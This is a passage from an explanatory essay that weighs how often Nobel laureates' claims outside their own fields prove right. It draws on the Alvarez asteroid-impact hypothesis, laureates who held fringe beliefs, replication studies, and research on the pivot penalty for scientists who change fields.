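In the 1970s Luis's son Walter, a geologist, was studying limestone near Gubbio in Italy that had formed on an ancient sea floor. A bed of clay about a centimetre thick marks the end of the Cretaceous there. The limestone below it is full of the shells of foraminifera, single-celled sea creatures, but the limestone just above has hardly any. The work began when Walter showed his father a piece and they wondered how long the clay had taken to settle.

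Luis suggested using meteorite dust to measure how long the clay had taken to form, since the dust falls on the Earth at a fairly steady rate. Meteorites contain much more of the metal iridium than the Earth's crust does, so more iridium in the clay would mean it had taken longer to form. Frank Asaro and Helen Michel, nuclear chemists at Berkeley, could measure tiny traces of the metal by bombarding a sample with neutrons and recording the gamma rays it gave off.

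In *Extraterrestrial Cause for the Cretaceous-Tertiary Extinction*, Alvarez, Alvarez and colleagues (1980) reported far too much iridium for it to be a sensible measure of how long the sediment took to settle. In Italy, the iridium in the part of the rock that acid doesn't dissolve rose about 30-fold, from about 0.3 to 9.1 parts per billion. In Denmark it rose about 160-fold, from about 0.26 to 41.6 parts per billion. In New Zealand, the boundary layer held about 20 times as much iridium as the limestone on either side.

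The team also considered more ordinary explanations. If extra dust from the Earth's crust had brought the iridium, the other 27 elements they measured in Italy should have risen sharply too, but none doubled. Two thin clay layers from just below the boundary had no detectable iridium, so clay does not automatically collect the metal.

Another possible source was a supernova, or exploding star. The physicist Wallace Tucker and the palaeontologist Dale Russell had proposed in 1971 that a nearby one killed the dinosaurs. Such an explosion should also have scattered plutonium-244, about half of which would still be in the clay. Asaro and Michel tested for it and at first detected it. According to Brysse's history thesis on the dispute, *'Off-Limits to No One'?* (2003), Asaro repeated the test after a senior colleague advised caution, found no plutonium, and eventually traced the first signal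 to a contaminated bottle of acid. The team then compared the two stable forms of iridium, whose proportions can differ by as much as a factor of two from one supernova to another. The proportions in the clay matched those of ordinary iridium to within 1.5%, so the team gave up the supernova explanation.

That left something from inside the solar system. Alvarez and colleagues proposed that an asteroid had thrown up so much dust that the sky stayed dark for several years, plants stopped growing and food chains collapsed. They estimated the asteroid's mass with the formula

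mass = (iridium per unit area × area of the Earth) ÷ (iridium fraction of a meteorite × fraction of dust that spreads worldwide).

They took the last figure, 22%, from the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, and admitted it might be badly wrong for an impact. They calculated that the asteroid was 6.6 km across from the Italian iridium and 14 km across from the Danish iridium. After including other estimates, they settled on 10 km, give or take 4. A crater specialist told them an object that size would leave a crater about 200 km wide.

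The paper openly described problems with its hypothesis. Nobody knew of a crater of the right age and size. The Danish clay held about eight times as much iridium as a simple mixture of asteroid and crust should. Some dinosaur fossils in New Mexico seemed younger than the extinction in the sea.

### The palaeontologists' case

Other researchers soon found the iridium too. Jan Smit and Jan Hertogen reported finding it in Spain two weeks before the Alvarez paper came out, though the Berkeley team had already announced its result at a meeting in January. In 1981 Carl Orth and colleagues found it in New Mexico in sediments that had formed on land, so the iridium had not simply come out of seawater.

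These finds supported an impact but did not show that it had caused the extinction. Clemens, Archibald and Hickey insisted on separating the two claims in *Out with a whimper not a bang* (1981). As Brysse explains, they could date the extinctions on land and at sea only to the same stretch of about 500,000 years, so either a sudden catastrophe or a slow decline was possible. In Montana, where William Clemens worked, the last dinosaur fossils lay two to three metres below the layer that geologists took as the boundary.

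The gap in Montana was weaker evidence than it looked. Dinosaur fossils are rare, so the highest one found probably comes from an animal that lived well before the last dinosaur. Russell, who had collected the New Zealand samples for the Alvarez team, argued that the record was too poor to show a gradual decline. A systematic search later narrowed the gap to 60 cm.

Palaeontologists were right, however, to doubt that the darkness lasted several years. They said that so long without sunlight would have killed far more species than died out, and in 1981 the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon calculated that the dust would have blocked the light for only a few months. Clemens also thought the pattern of survival was too complicated to have a single cause, since marsupials, for instance, suffered much more than other mammals. That is still a fair question, but a single disaster can kill unevenly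 if animals differ in what they eat and where they shelter.

In 1988 Luis Alvarez told the *New York Times* that palaeontologists were "more like stamp collectors" than good scientists.

Whether Luis Alvarez's claim that an impact killed the dinosaurs was fringe depends on who counts as an expert. At the 1985 meeting of the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology, 118 people answered a journalist's poll, and only 5 thought an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Another 51 accepted the impact but blamed the extinction on something else. A wider survey in 1984 covered 627 palaeontologists and other earth scientists in several countries. By Brysse's calculation, about 16% thought an impact had caused the mass extinction, 31% accepted the impact but not as the cause, and 21% denied that an impact had happened. So the claim was fringe among dinosaur specialists and a minority view among earth scientists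 in general. In 1980 it was more new than fringe, although the historian William Glen describes a generally sceptical first reception. Geologists had preferred slow causes to sudden ones for over a century.

### The crater and the volcanoes

Glen Penfield, an oil-exploration geophysicist, had already found the crater, a huge buried ring on Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula. In 1981 he and Antonio Camargo, of the state oil company Pemex, described it at a conference to an audience of twenty, according to Texas Monthly's *Cretaceous Crash*. The scientists hunting for the crater didn't follow the oil business, and they learned of it about ten years later from a reporter who remembered the talk.

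Hildebrand, Penfield and colleagues, in *Chicxulub crater* (1991), identified the ring as an impact crater 180 km wide, close to the 200 km given in the 1980 paper. Rock from old oil wells there showed damage from an intense shock. *New links between the Chicxulub impact structure and the Cretaceous/Tertiary boundary* (1992) used core samples to tie the crater to the boundary layer. Researchers have since found iridium and shocked quartz at boundary sites around the world, as *Unraveling the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary event across the Gulf of Mexico* (2026) describes.

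The main rival explanation was volcanic. The geologists Charles Officer and Charles Drake argued that the dinosaurs disappeared gradually during a period of intense eruptions, which cooled the climate and caused severe acid rain (Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, *Dartmouth profs propose new theory on dinosaur extinction*, 1986). Eruptions did build the Deccan Traps, a vast stack of lava in India, starting before the impact and continuing after it. But they don't explain the crater or the shocked quartz, and they lasted too long to account easily for the abrupt losses at sea. In 2010 a large group of scientists reviewed the evidence and concluded that the impact was the likely cause, though Earth Magazine's *Do impacts trigger extinctions?* notes that a few doubters remained.

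They are still a minority. *Darkness and body size shaped end-Cretaceous marine extinction patterns* (2026) considers both causes and finds "overwhelming evidence" that the impact triggered the marine extinction. Research on the volcanoes continues. For example, *Earth orbital rhythms links timing of Deccan trap volcanism phases* (2025) examines how the phases of eruption line up with changes in climate. The eruptions may have stressed some species before the asteroid hit.

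Researchers now argue more about how the impact killed. *Reduced contribution of sulfur to the mass extinction* (2025) puts the sulphur released at about 67 billion tonnes, roughly a fifth of earlier estimates, which suggests a milder winter after the impact. A study of nickel in the boundary clay found that the asteroid itself probably brought little sulphur (Williams, 2026, *Researchers Narrow Down the Type of Meteorite that Killed the Dinosaurs*). Philippe Claeys, who worked on the study, thinks fine debris did most of the damage. Another proposal is that dust trapped heat and killed the dinosaurs within hours (Riddle, 2026, *Heat-trapping asteroid dust may have incinerated the dinosaurs within hours*).

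The 1980 suggestion by Alvarez and colleagues that impacts might also have caused the other great extinctions has held up poorly. *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability* (2026) attributes most mass extinctions of the past 540 million years to huge volcanic eruptions.

### Physicists and chemists in biology

Linus Pauling had a great success in medicine long before he took up vitamin C. In 1945 William Castle, a Harvard doctor, told him that in sickle-cell anaemia the red blood cells change shape when the blood is short of oxygen. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, so Pauling guessed that the patients' haemoglobin was abnormal. He gave the problem to Harvey Itano, a young doctor working in his laboratory. In 1949 Pauling, Itano and two colleagues reported in *Science* that patients' haemoglobin moved differently in an electric field than healthy people's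 did. Healthy carriers of the condition had both kinds. By 1957 Vernon Ingram, a biochemist in Cambridge, had traced the difference to a single amino acid.

Pauling's claim was new, but nobody would have called it fringe, because doctors had no established explanation for it to contradict. Most of it was also within his field. He had studied haemoglobin since the 1930s, and Castle and Itano knew the medicine.

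Max Delbrück moved further from his original field, theoretical physics. He worked with geneticists in Berlin in the 1930s, then spent years in the United States learning to experiment on viruses that infect bacteria. In 1943 he and the microbiologist Salvador Luria tested whether exposure to a virus makes bacteria resistant or a few already carry a resistant mutation. If exposure causes resistance, similar cultures should have similar numbers of survivors. But if mutations happen beforehand, a culture in which one happened early will contain many resistant descendants. In one set of 20 cultures, 11 had no survivors and one had 107, which is far more uneven than exposure would produce. Many bacteriologists still believed that bacteria adapted directly, so Delbrück was taking a side in an active dispute.

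Francis Crick was also a physicist, and worked on naval mines during the Second World War. He began retraining in biology in 1947, and by 1953 he had spent several years using X-rays to work out the structure of proteins. His partner, James Watson, was a biologist who had studied under Luria. They relied on X-ray measurements of DNA by Rosalind Franklin and others at King's College London. Their double helix was a new answer to a question specialists were already racing to settle. It also suggested that each strand serves as a template for a new one. Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl confirmed this in 1958 by growing bacteria in heavy nitrogen and then moving them to light nitrogen. After one round of copying, each DNA molecule was half heavy and half light.

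Of the four, only Alvarez had already won a Nobel Prize when he made his claim. Physics World's *Life beyond the Nobel* (2021) notes that physicists who become known for work in a new area have often changed direction well before their prize. Alvarez's claim was also the only one that some experts considered fringe.

### Features that failures share

These few cases were chosen because the claims succeeded, so they cannot prove a rule for judging other claims. We also need to know how often failed claims have the same features. Suppose every correct outside claim involves a collaborator from the field, and so do half of the wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is then 2, meaning that having such a collaborator only doubles the odds that a claim is true. A claim that starts with a 1 in 20 chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 19, rises to odds of 2 to 19, which is still less than a 10% chance.

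A measurable prediction counts strongly in a claim's favour once it has come true. Before then it still counts a little, because people with a weak case may avoid making one. The asteroid claim predicted iridium at other sites and a very large crater somewhere. Pauling's defence of vitamin C also predicted that cancer patients who had never had chemotherapy would benefit, and the supernova theory predicted plutonium in the clay, but both of those predictions failed.

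Alvarez gave up the supernova idea when the tests went against it, whereas Pauling explained away both Mayo Clinic trials, but the contrast isn't clear-cut. Alvarez had held the supernova idea only briefly, and no test of the impact itself ever went badly against him, so we don't know how he would have responded to one that did. When the New Mexico fossils seemed not to fit the impact hypothesis, he and his colleagues predicted that the dates would turn out to be wrong, and Pauling could have said something similar about the Mayo trials.

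Having an expert collaborator doesn't separate the successes from the failures either. Pauling worked on cancer with Ewan Cameron, a surgeon, and Tucker worked on the supernova hypothesis with a dinosaur specialist. What the collaborator does probably matters more. Asaro's second plutonium test kept the Alvarez team from announcing a false discovery, but Cameron and Pauling published their comparison without fixing the mismatched starting dates. Retraining in the new field doesn't guarantee success. Cyril Hinshelwood, who shared the 1956 chemistry prize, spent years experimenting on bacteria and argued that they become resistant to drugs mainly by adjusting their own chemistry. In 1952 Joshua and Esther Lederberg showed that resistant bacteria were already present in cultures that had never been exposed to the drug.

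The asteroid paper, published in *Science*, described its methods and weak points. Luis Alvarez and his colleagues had already shown their estimates to specialists on asteroids and craters. But Tucker and Russell also published the supernova theory in *Nature*, and Pauling and Cameron published their cancer figures in a leading journal. Open publication mainly makes errors easier to find, as it did for the cancer figures. A lack of open publication is more informative. Luc Montagnier, for instance, published his work on DNA signals in a journal whose editorial board he chaired.

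Independent confirmation comes closest to separating the claims that proved right from those that did not, but partly because it is how we know which were right. It can also mislead. Japanese doctors reported that vitamin C prolonged the lives of cancer patients, which seemed to confirm Cameron's result, but they too had no randomised controls. By contrast, the evidence for the impact came from chemists measuring iridium, geologists examining quartz, and geophysicists mapping a buried crater. A mistake in one of these methods would not have produced the others' results.

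## How often are such claims right?

Someone deciding whether to believe a laureate's fringe claim needs to know what share of such claims turn out to be true. That share is harder to estimate than the share of laureates who ever adopt a fringe claim or the share of true discoveries that experts at first resisted, so it is tempting to use one of those instead.

### How many laureates adopt a fringe claim?

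Lilienfeld and colleagues searched for laureates who held what they call weird ideas. To qualify, an idea had to be impossible or highly implausible given what scientists know, be rejected by virtually all experts, and rest mostly on anecdotes or uncorroborated evidence. They adapted these criteria from the writer Michael Shermer and call them "admittedly fuzzy". They also looked for laureates who had held the idea with conviction for much of their careers, because they see nothing wrong with a scientist just considering a strange idea.

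The paper describes seven laureates at length (Pauling, Shockley, Josephson, Tinbergen, Mullis, Ignarro and Montagnier) and lists fourteen more in a table. Pierre Curie, Lord Rayleigh, J. J. Thomson, Santiago Ramón y Cajal and Charles Richet took an interest in séances or psychic phenomena. Wolfgang Pauli worked with the psychiatrist Carl Jung on "synchronicity", the idea that coincidences can be connected without one event causing the other. Philipp Lenard and Alexis Carrel promoted Nazi racial theories, and James Watson claimed that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people. Egas Moniz promoted lobotomy, Julian Schwinger worked on cold fusion, and Ivar Giaever dismissed global warming. Arthur Schawlow supported facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies a disabled person's hand while they type. Controlled tests have shown that the helper usually ends up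 choosing the words. Richard Smalley, a chemist, rejected evolution.

Twenty-one of 664 science laureates is 3.2%. That is enough to show that at least a few brilliant scientists have held very strange beliefs, which is all Lilienfeld and colleagues use their cases to prove, but it is not an estimate of how many have.

The main problem is that the table includes only the names its compilers could find, and nobody has gone through the letters and interviews of the other 643 laureates. Johannes Stark, who won the 1919 physics prize, campaigned for "Aryan physics" alongside Lenard, yet only Lenard is in the table. John Clauser, the climate sceptic, is missing because he had not yet won his prize. If the table contains one in three of the laureates who belong in it, the real share is nearly 10%.

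Three of the names in the table arguably shouldn't be there. Moniz was a neurologist who won the 1949 medicine prize for lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain. The operation did great harm, but his claim that it helped psychiatric patients was close to his own field, and it wasn't fringe in 1949, when the Nobel committee agreed with him. The table lists Thomson only for an interest in psychic phenomena and 34 years' membership of the Society for Psychical Research, and Rayleigh only for a fondness for the subject and a term as the society's president. Neither entry shows that he held a particular belief. Without these three, the share falls to 2.7%.

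Early laureates are also overrepresented on the list. Seven of the 21 had won their prizes by 1913, when there were only 45 science laureates, so the list includes about 16% of the winners up to then and 2% of those since. Early physicists may have been more open to such ideas, since many respectable scientists of the time thought mediums worth investigating. But biographers have also had a century to read the early laureates' papers, while a living chemist who privately believes in telepathy is unlikely to be listed.

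A name on the list also doesn't mean that the prize had anything to do with the belief. Richet was president of the Society for Psychical Research in 1905, eight years before he won.

### Are laureates worse than other scientists?

Nobody knows, as Lilienfeld and colleagues acknowledge. A fair comparison would need the same information about scientists who never won a Nobel. The closest available evidence is a handful of surveys about extrasensory perception (ESP), the supposed ability to learn things without using the senses.

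The sociologist James McClenon published a survey in 1982 of "elite" scientists (council members and certain committee members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science). According to Alcock's 1987 critical review, *Parapsychology*, fewer than 4% of the 339 who replied considered ESP scientifically established. Another 25% thought it a likely possibility, and half called it impossible or a remote possibility. They were more sceptical than any other group surveyed in the previous twenty years.

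In Wagner and Monnet's 1979 survey of American professors, 55% of natural scientists called ESP either established or likely, compared with at most 29% of the elite scientists McClenon surveyed. The figure was 73% among professors in the humanities, arts and education. It was lowest, at 34%, among psychologists, whose training is the most relevant. However, only about half of the professors replied, and Alcock warns that people's attitude to ESP probably affects whether they answer a questionnaire about it.

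Gallup found that 49% of American adults believed in ESP in 1990 and 41% in 2005. Leading scientists seem more sceptical than most people, but the gap is only approximate because Gallup's questions differed from those put to the scientists.

If laureates thought like McClenon's elite, up to 26 of the 664 would consider ESP established, and up to about 190 would consider it established or likely. The list has only seven people with a known interest in psychic phenomena or something similar, but this doesn't show that laureates are unusually skeptical. Everyone in a survey is asked privately, while the list includes only people whose interest became public and that someone thought worth recording.

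The same problem can make laureates look more prone to fringe ideas than their colleagues. Paul Nurse, who shared the 2001 medicine prize, has said that after he won, journalists began to take him seriously on issues he knew little about. If a laureate and a colleague hold the same fringe opinion, a reporter is far more likely to print the laureate's. So laureates could be no more prone to fringe ideas than other scientists and still supply most of the famous examples.

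### How many of the claims are true?

The list can't show how often such claims are right, because it includes only ideas that experts reject today. A fringe claim that later won them over would never appear. Most dinosaur specialists once rejected Luis Alvarez's impact theory, but it turned out to be right, so he doesn't qualify and isn't listed.

Writers label a laureate's venture into another field after the result is known, calling it Nobel disease if it failed and interdisciplinary research if it succeeded. Someone who searches for "Nobel disease" will therefore find almost nothing but failures, and reading about great interdisciplinary discoveries has the opposite bias. No one has reported an unbiased sample.

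We can still ask how much the missing cases matter. Leave out Moniz and count one claim for each of the other laureates on the list, which gives 20 failures. Alvarez is the only laureate discussed so far whose claim was both arguably fringe and right, so there is one success, and the recorded odds are 1 to 20. These can be corrected with the formula

corrected odds = recorded odds × (share of failures recorded ÷ share of successes recorded).

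| Assumption about missing cases | Failed claims | True claims | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is missing | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Four in five failures are missing, but no successes | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| Half of the failures and four in five successes are missing | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| Four in five successes are missing, but no failures | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Nineteen in twenty successes are missing, but no failures | 20 | 20 | 50% |

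Missing cases distort the estimated success rate only if successes are missing more or less often than failures. If half of each are missing, the estimate is still 5%.

The 50% row is hard to believe. It would require nineteen more laureates to have been right when nearly all the experts in another field disagreed, without anyone noticing the pattern, even though successes that large change textbooks. Smaller successes could easily have escaped notice, but so could smaller failures, such as a physicist's wrong idea about nutrition that nobody bothered to refute. A rate between 1% and 10% seems most likely, and 5% is a reasonable working figure.

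That figure could easily be several times too high or too low because it depends on a single success. If the relevant experts are earth scientists in general, Alvarez's claim was a minority view, and the number of successes drops to zero. The 21 cases are certainly not a random sample, but even if they were, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.1% to 24%.

The 1 in 20 figure is also an average over very different claims. Telepathy and Montagnier's water memory conflict with a great deal of well-tested physics and chemistry, so claims like these deserve much worse starting odds. Alvarez's asteroid impact conflicted mostly with geologists' preference for slow causes, and scientists already knew that asteroids sometimes hit planets, so a claim like his deserves better odds than 1 in 20.

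### A check from replication studies

Some evidence from ordinary science suggests that 1 in 20 isn't too harsh an estimate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported on repeating 100 published experiments. 97% of the originals had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the more surprising effects were confirmed less often. Another team repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* and confirmed 13. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers and succeeded with 6.

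Between about 11% and 62% of the findings held up, depending on the field and how the researchers chose the papers. These findings came from specialists working in their own fields, with data that had satisfied referees. A laureate's fringe claim usually lacks at least one of these advantages, and nearly all the experts have already judged it improbable, so it should hold up less often.

Anna Dreber and colleagues came closer to measuring how likely an idea is to be true before anyone has tested it. They had researchers bet on which of the psychology experiments would replicate, and used the betting prices to estimate that the typical hypothesis had started with about a 9% chance of being true. If that is right for ideas that specialists thought worth testing, 5% looks, if anything, too high for ideas they reject.

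The comparison is loose. A replication can fail because the second team made a mistake, and a claim can be true even if the experiment behind it was bad. Psychologists also test many small effects, whereas laureates tend to make large claims about how the world works.

### "They laughed at the great discoveries too"

Defenders of fringe ideas often reply, correctly, that experts have resisted many discoveries that later proved right. The sociologist Bernard Barber collected cases in *Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery*, published in *Science* in 1961. In its subtitle, he complained that resistance by scientists had received less scrutiny than religious and ideological resistance (quoted in a letter by the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, *resistance to scientific discovery*, 2004). Barber thought scientists resisted new ideas partly because of the theories they already held and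 partly because of who was proposing the ideas. Many doctors, for example, dismissed Louis Pasteur's germ theory because he was a chemist. A committee of the British Association once rejected a paper that had lost its author's name, then found merit in it after learning that Lord Rayleigh had written it.

Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, searched laureates' lectures, memoirs and interviews and found 19 future laureates whose discoveries met scepticism from other scientists, and 24 who had trouble with editors or referees. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether he could alter a chosen gene in mammalian cells. The reviewers refused because they saw only a "vanishingly small probability" that the new DNA would find its matching sequence. Four years later he applied again with good evidence that it did,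 and the reviewers wrote that they were glad he hadn't followed their advice.

Most of the obstacles were more ordinary than that. *Nature* turned down Hans Krebs's 1937 paper on the citric acid cycle, a central part of how cells get energy, because it already had enough letters for seven or eight weeks. It offered to hold the paper until there was room, but Krebs sent it to another journal, which published it within two months. The *Journal of Chemical Physics* twice rejected Richard Ernst's paper on a faster form of magnetic resonance for not being original enough, which is nearly the opposite of calling it fringe. A biochemical journal found Arne Tiselius's work on separating proteins too "physical", but it got an immediate and enthusiastic response when he published it elsewhere.

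More recent stories are similar. *Nature* also rejected a paper by Peter Ratcliffe in 1992, citing "the competition for space". He shared the medicine prize 27 years later (Inquirer's *Not so fast*). According to Nautilus' *The Prizefighters* (2024), the University of Pennsylvania repeatedly demoted Katalin Karikó, whose research led to the COVID-19 vaccines, because she wasn't bringing in enough money. These decisions look foolish now, but they don't show that nearly all experts thought the ideas were false.

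Sometimes the critics were right. A referee for *Physical Review Letters* found real mistakes in Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, a behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, and Laughlin had to produce a better one. A journal rejected Frank Macfarlane Burnet's early work on antibodies for lack of experimental support, so he collected more data.

Campanario's two groups include at most 43 people between them, or about 8% of the science laureates at the time. The true share may well be higher, because he used only laureates' own accounts and many laureates never wrote about how their work was received. But laureates may also exaggerate the opposition in hindsight. Campanario warns that his sample wasn't systematic and that the results don't generalise to all laureates.

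Even if experts resist a large share of true discoveries, it doesn't follow that a resisted idea is likely to be true. Suppose scientists propose 10,000 bold ideas, of which 100 are true, and experts resist 40 of the true ideas and 90% of the false ones, which is 8,910. Only 40 of the 8,950 resisted ideas are true, or about 0.4%, although a historian could write a long book about those 40. Since 1% of all the ideas are true, learning that experts resist an idea should lower our confidence in it by more than half.

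In the most extreme case, experts resist all 100 true ideas. Then 100 of the 9,010 resisted ideas are true, or 1.1%. Resistance counts in an idea's favour only if experts resist true ideas more often than false ones, and even in this case it counts for little. Neither Barber nor Campanario tried to show that experts resist true ideas more often, since neither counted the false ideas that experts had resisted.

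Mullis and Ignarro are among both Campanario's laureates and the seven whom Lilienfeld and colleagues describe at length. *Nature* and *Science* both rejected one of Mullis's first papers on PCR. A scientist who was right despite such rejections may find it easy to dismiss the next one, but Mullis's success with PCR has no bearing on whether HIV causes AIDS.

### A study that could settle it

A good study would begin with a random sample of laureates, or with all 664. For each one, researchers would record every claim outside the laureate's field that they could find in papers, books, interviews and letters, including the dull and correct ones. They would need to do this before checking how any of the claims turned out.

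Two separate groups of specialists would then score the claims without knowing who had made them. One group would use textbooks and reviews from when each claim was made to judge whether nearly all experts rejected it. The other would use today's evidence to mark each claim true, false or unsettled. If the same people did both jobs, they might remember a claim that proved right as less outlandish than it had seemed. Hiding the names wouldn't always work, since most doctors would recognise Pauling's views on vitamin C.

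The study would also need matched controls: scientists of the same age and discipline, with equally good work, who never won. Unsuccessful nominees are the obvious choice. *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) compared physics and chemistry laureates with other nominees, but it measured how central they were in the scientific literature, not whether they held odd beliefs. It found a "halo effect" in the years after a prize, so researchers should match the two groups on their records before the prize. They would also need to account for the extra interviews laureates give, perhaps by comparing only what both groups published. Nominations are kept secret for 50 years, so recent nominees can't be used as controls.

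Researchers could test whether the prize itself changes people by borrowing a method from *Scientific elite revisited* (2020). That study sorted the papers of 283 laureates into topics by grouping each laureate's papers that cite the same earlier work. It then measured how often a paper from the four years before the prize shared a topic with one from the four years after, and repeated the calculation around a randomly chosen year instead. This comparison is needed because scientists change topics as they get older, which could otherwise look like an effect of winning. A study of fringe claims would also need sources other than papers, to include Giaever's talk and Mullis's autobiography.

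Such a study would show fairly precisely how many laureates adopt fringe claims and whether their colleagues do so as often, but less precisely how many of the claims are true. If 10% of the 664 laureates had each made one fringe claim, and 3 of those 66 claims were right, the 95% confidence interval for the share of right claims would run from about 1% to 13%. Researchers could narrow it by adding the colleagues' fringe claims, provided the colleagues were right about as often as the laureates.

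## Does skill in one science carry over to another?

Winning a Nobel Prize usually takes intelligence, persistence and a good sense of which problems are ready to be solved, and these probably help somewhat in another science. Famous cases like Pauling's can't show how much they help, because writers chose those cases for being striking. But scientists often change subjects, and researchers have measured what happens to their work when they do.

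### The pivot penalty

The largest study of these moves appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Hill, Yin and colleagues, in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined 25.8 million papers and measured how far each one lay from its authors' earlier work. They judged a paper's subject by the journals it cites. For each author, they counted how often the new paper cited each journal, did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years, and compared the two lists with the formula

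pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) ÷ (|**a**| × |**b**|).

Here **a** and **b** are the two lists of counts. We get **a** · **b** by multiplying the two counts for each journal and adding up the results. |**a**| is the square root of the sum of the squared counts in **a**. A pivot size of 0 means the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 means it cites none of them.

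Suppose a chemist's recent papers cite a chemistry journal 8 times and a biochemistry journal 6 times. The next paper cites the biochemistry journal 6 times and a medical journal 8 times. Only the biochemistry journal appears in both, so **a** · **b** is 6 × 6, or 36. Both |**a**| and |**b**| are 10, so the pivot size is 1 − 36/(10 × 10), or 0.64.

Hill and colleagues called a paper a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year. Among the papers closest to their authors' earlier work, 7.4% were hits, compared with 2.2% of the most distant. The closest papers received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, and the most distant received about 55% fewer. The same decline with distance appeared in 93.5% of fields. The exceptions were tiny, and one of the few clear ones was visual arts and crafts.

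Papers far from an author's earlier work are also harder to publish. The team followed about a million 2015–2018 preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them). Almost all of those closest to their authors' earlier work reached a journal within five years, but the publication rate of the most distant was 35% lower. The study counts only published papers as hits, so the 2.2% hit rate falls to about 1.4% if we include the unpublished ones.

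Part of the gap may arise because weaker scientists move between fields more often. To check, Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers. The gap shrank but didn't disappear, so the kind of person who moves explains some of it, and the move itself seems to matter too.

Hill and colleagues also studied scientists who had been pushed into moving. When a journal retracts a paper, people building on it have a reason to look for other work to do. They followed scientists who had cited any of 13,455 retracted papers, excluding anyone who had written one, and compared them with scientists who had cited other papers from the same journals and years. After the retractions, the affected scientists moved further from their earlier work than the comparison group and wrote fewer hit papers. This is better evidence than simply comparing scientists who moved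 with those who stayed, though a retraction can also harm people's work in other ways, such as by making their unfinished projects worthless.

Large teams and teams with new co-authors wrote more hit papers, but within each group, papers far from their authors' earlier work still did worse. The same penalty appeared in COVID-19 research, which was a good test because scientists from many fields rushed into it, often with people they had never worked with before.

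### What the penalty does and doesn't measure

Citations measure attention, and wrong ideas can get plenty of it. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism has over a thousand citations, many from people refuting it. In Undark's *The Many Perils of the 'Pivot Penalty'*, the evolutionary biologist C. Brandon Ogbunu gives Erwin Schrödinger as an example of a successful pivot. Schrödinger shared the 1933 physics prize and in 1944 published *What Is Life?*, a short, hugely influential book that drew several physicists into biology. But the biochemist Max Perutz later judged that the book's correct ideas weren't new and that most of Schrödinger's original ones were already known to be false.

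Ogbunu also argues that the penalty partly reflects professional networks, since readers may ignore a good paper because they don't recognise the author's name. Reputation probably explains part of the gap. But Hill and colleagues also found a penalty in patents, where they could use a measure that doesn't depend on citations. When a company receives a patent, its share price tends to move according to what investors think the patent is worth. By this measure, patents far from the inventor's earlier work were less valuable.

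A study of doctoral applicants separates reputation from skill a little better, since hardly any applicant has a reputation yet. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that universities were less likely to admit applicants who wanted to change discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who published in the new discipline removed roughly three quarters of this disadvantage, so connections mattered. But the applicants who changed discipline and were admitted were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptional work. If admissions committees had only been prejudiced against outsiders, the few they accepted should have done unusually well.

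In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer questioned measuring distance by journal rather than by field. Hill and colleagues still found the penalty when they reran the analysis with 154 fields instead of some 40,000 journals. Using a coarser division of science into 22 fields, they also estimated that publishing in a new field has, in recent years, been associated with a drop of about 40% in the chance of a hit.

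Two other studies seem to show the opposite. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' early papers with their late ones and found that the scientists who changed direction most had the largest gains in citations. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) found that machine-learning researchers who stuck to their old topics after 2013, when deep learning was taking over, published more papers but had less impact.

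These results are more consistent with the pivot penalty than they appear. A biologist who moves gradually from frogs to genetics over twenty years ends up far from the original subject, but each paper may be close to the previous few. The biologist also has time to become an expert again, as Francis Crick did when he spent years retraining before the double helix. There may also be a statistical effect, since scientists whose early papers did badly have the most reason to change fields and the most room to improve. The machine-learning result comes from a field whose methods changed so fast that everyone had to learn new ones, which made long experience with the old ones less useful than usual.

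The study's main limitation for judging laureates is that hardly any of its millions of papers are fringe. A typical large pivot is something like an engineer writing about hospital ventilators. We also can't read the 2.2% as the chance that an outsider's claim is true, because a paper can be right without being a hit. The study does show that a scientist's usual standard of work is a poor guide to what they will produce far outside their field.

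### What laureates do after the prize

Laureates often change topic. *Scientific elite revisited* reports that laureates' papers from shortly before and shortly after the prize shared a topic 36.8% of the time, compared with 45.2% for papers on either side of a randomly chosen year. Laureates also took up topics they had never published on far more often than expected by chance (14.2% compared with 1.8%).

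Jean-Marie Lehn shared the 1987 chemistry prize for making cryptands, cage-shaped molecules that trap metal ions. Until then he had worked on almost nothing else. Over the next ten years he mainly studied how molecules assemble themselves into larger structures, which was new to him. But this was still chemistry, and most of the new topics in the study are probably also within the laureate's own field. A laureate who makes such a move takes a much smaller risk than one who goes from studying chemical bonds to studying cancer.

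The impact of laureates' papers fell by an average of 11.1% in the year after the prize. It fell by 18.1% for physicists, 13.4% for medicine laureates and only 4.8% for chemists. By the fourth year the average was back to about where it had been in the year of the prize, and the number of papers had hardly changed. The study doesn't establish that laureates do worse because they are beginners in a new topic and recover once they have learned it, since the change of topic and the change in impact may just happen at the same time. It does rule out the common story that laureates stop working or never do good work again.

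Mathematics provides a cleaner comparison. The Fields Medal, its most prestigious prize, goes every four years to at most four people who are no older than about 40. The age limit makes winning partly a matter of luck. Oded Schramm, for example, would almost certainly have won in 2002 if he had been born a little over three weeks later. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 mathematicians who had won other major prizes and whose early work was cited about as often.

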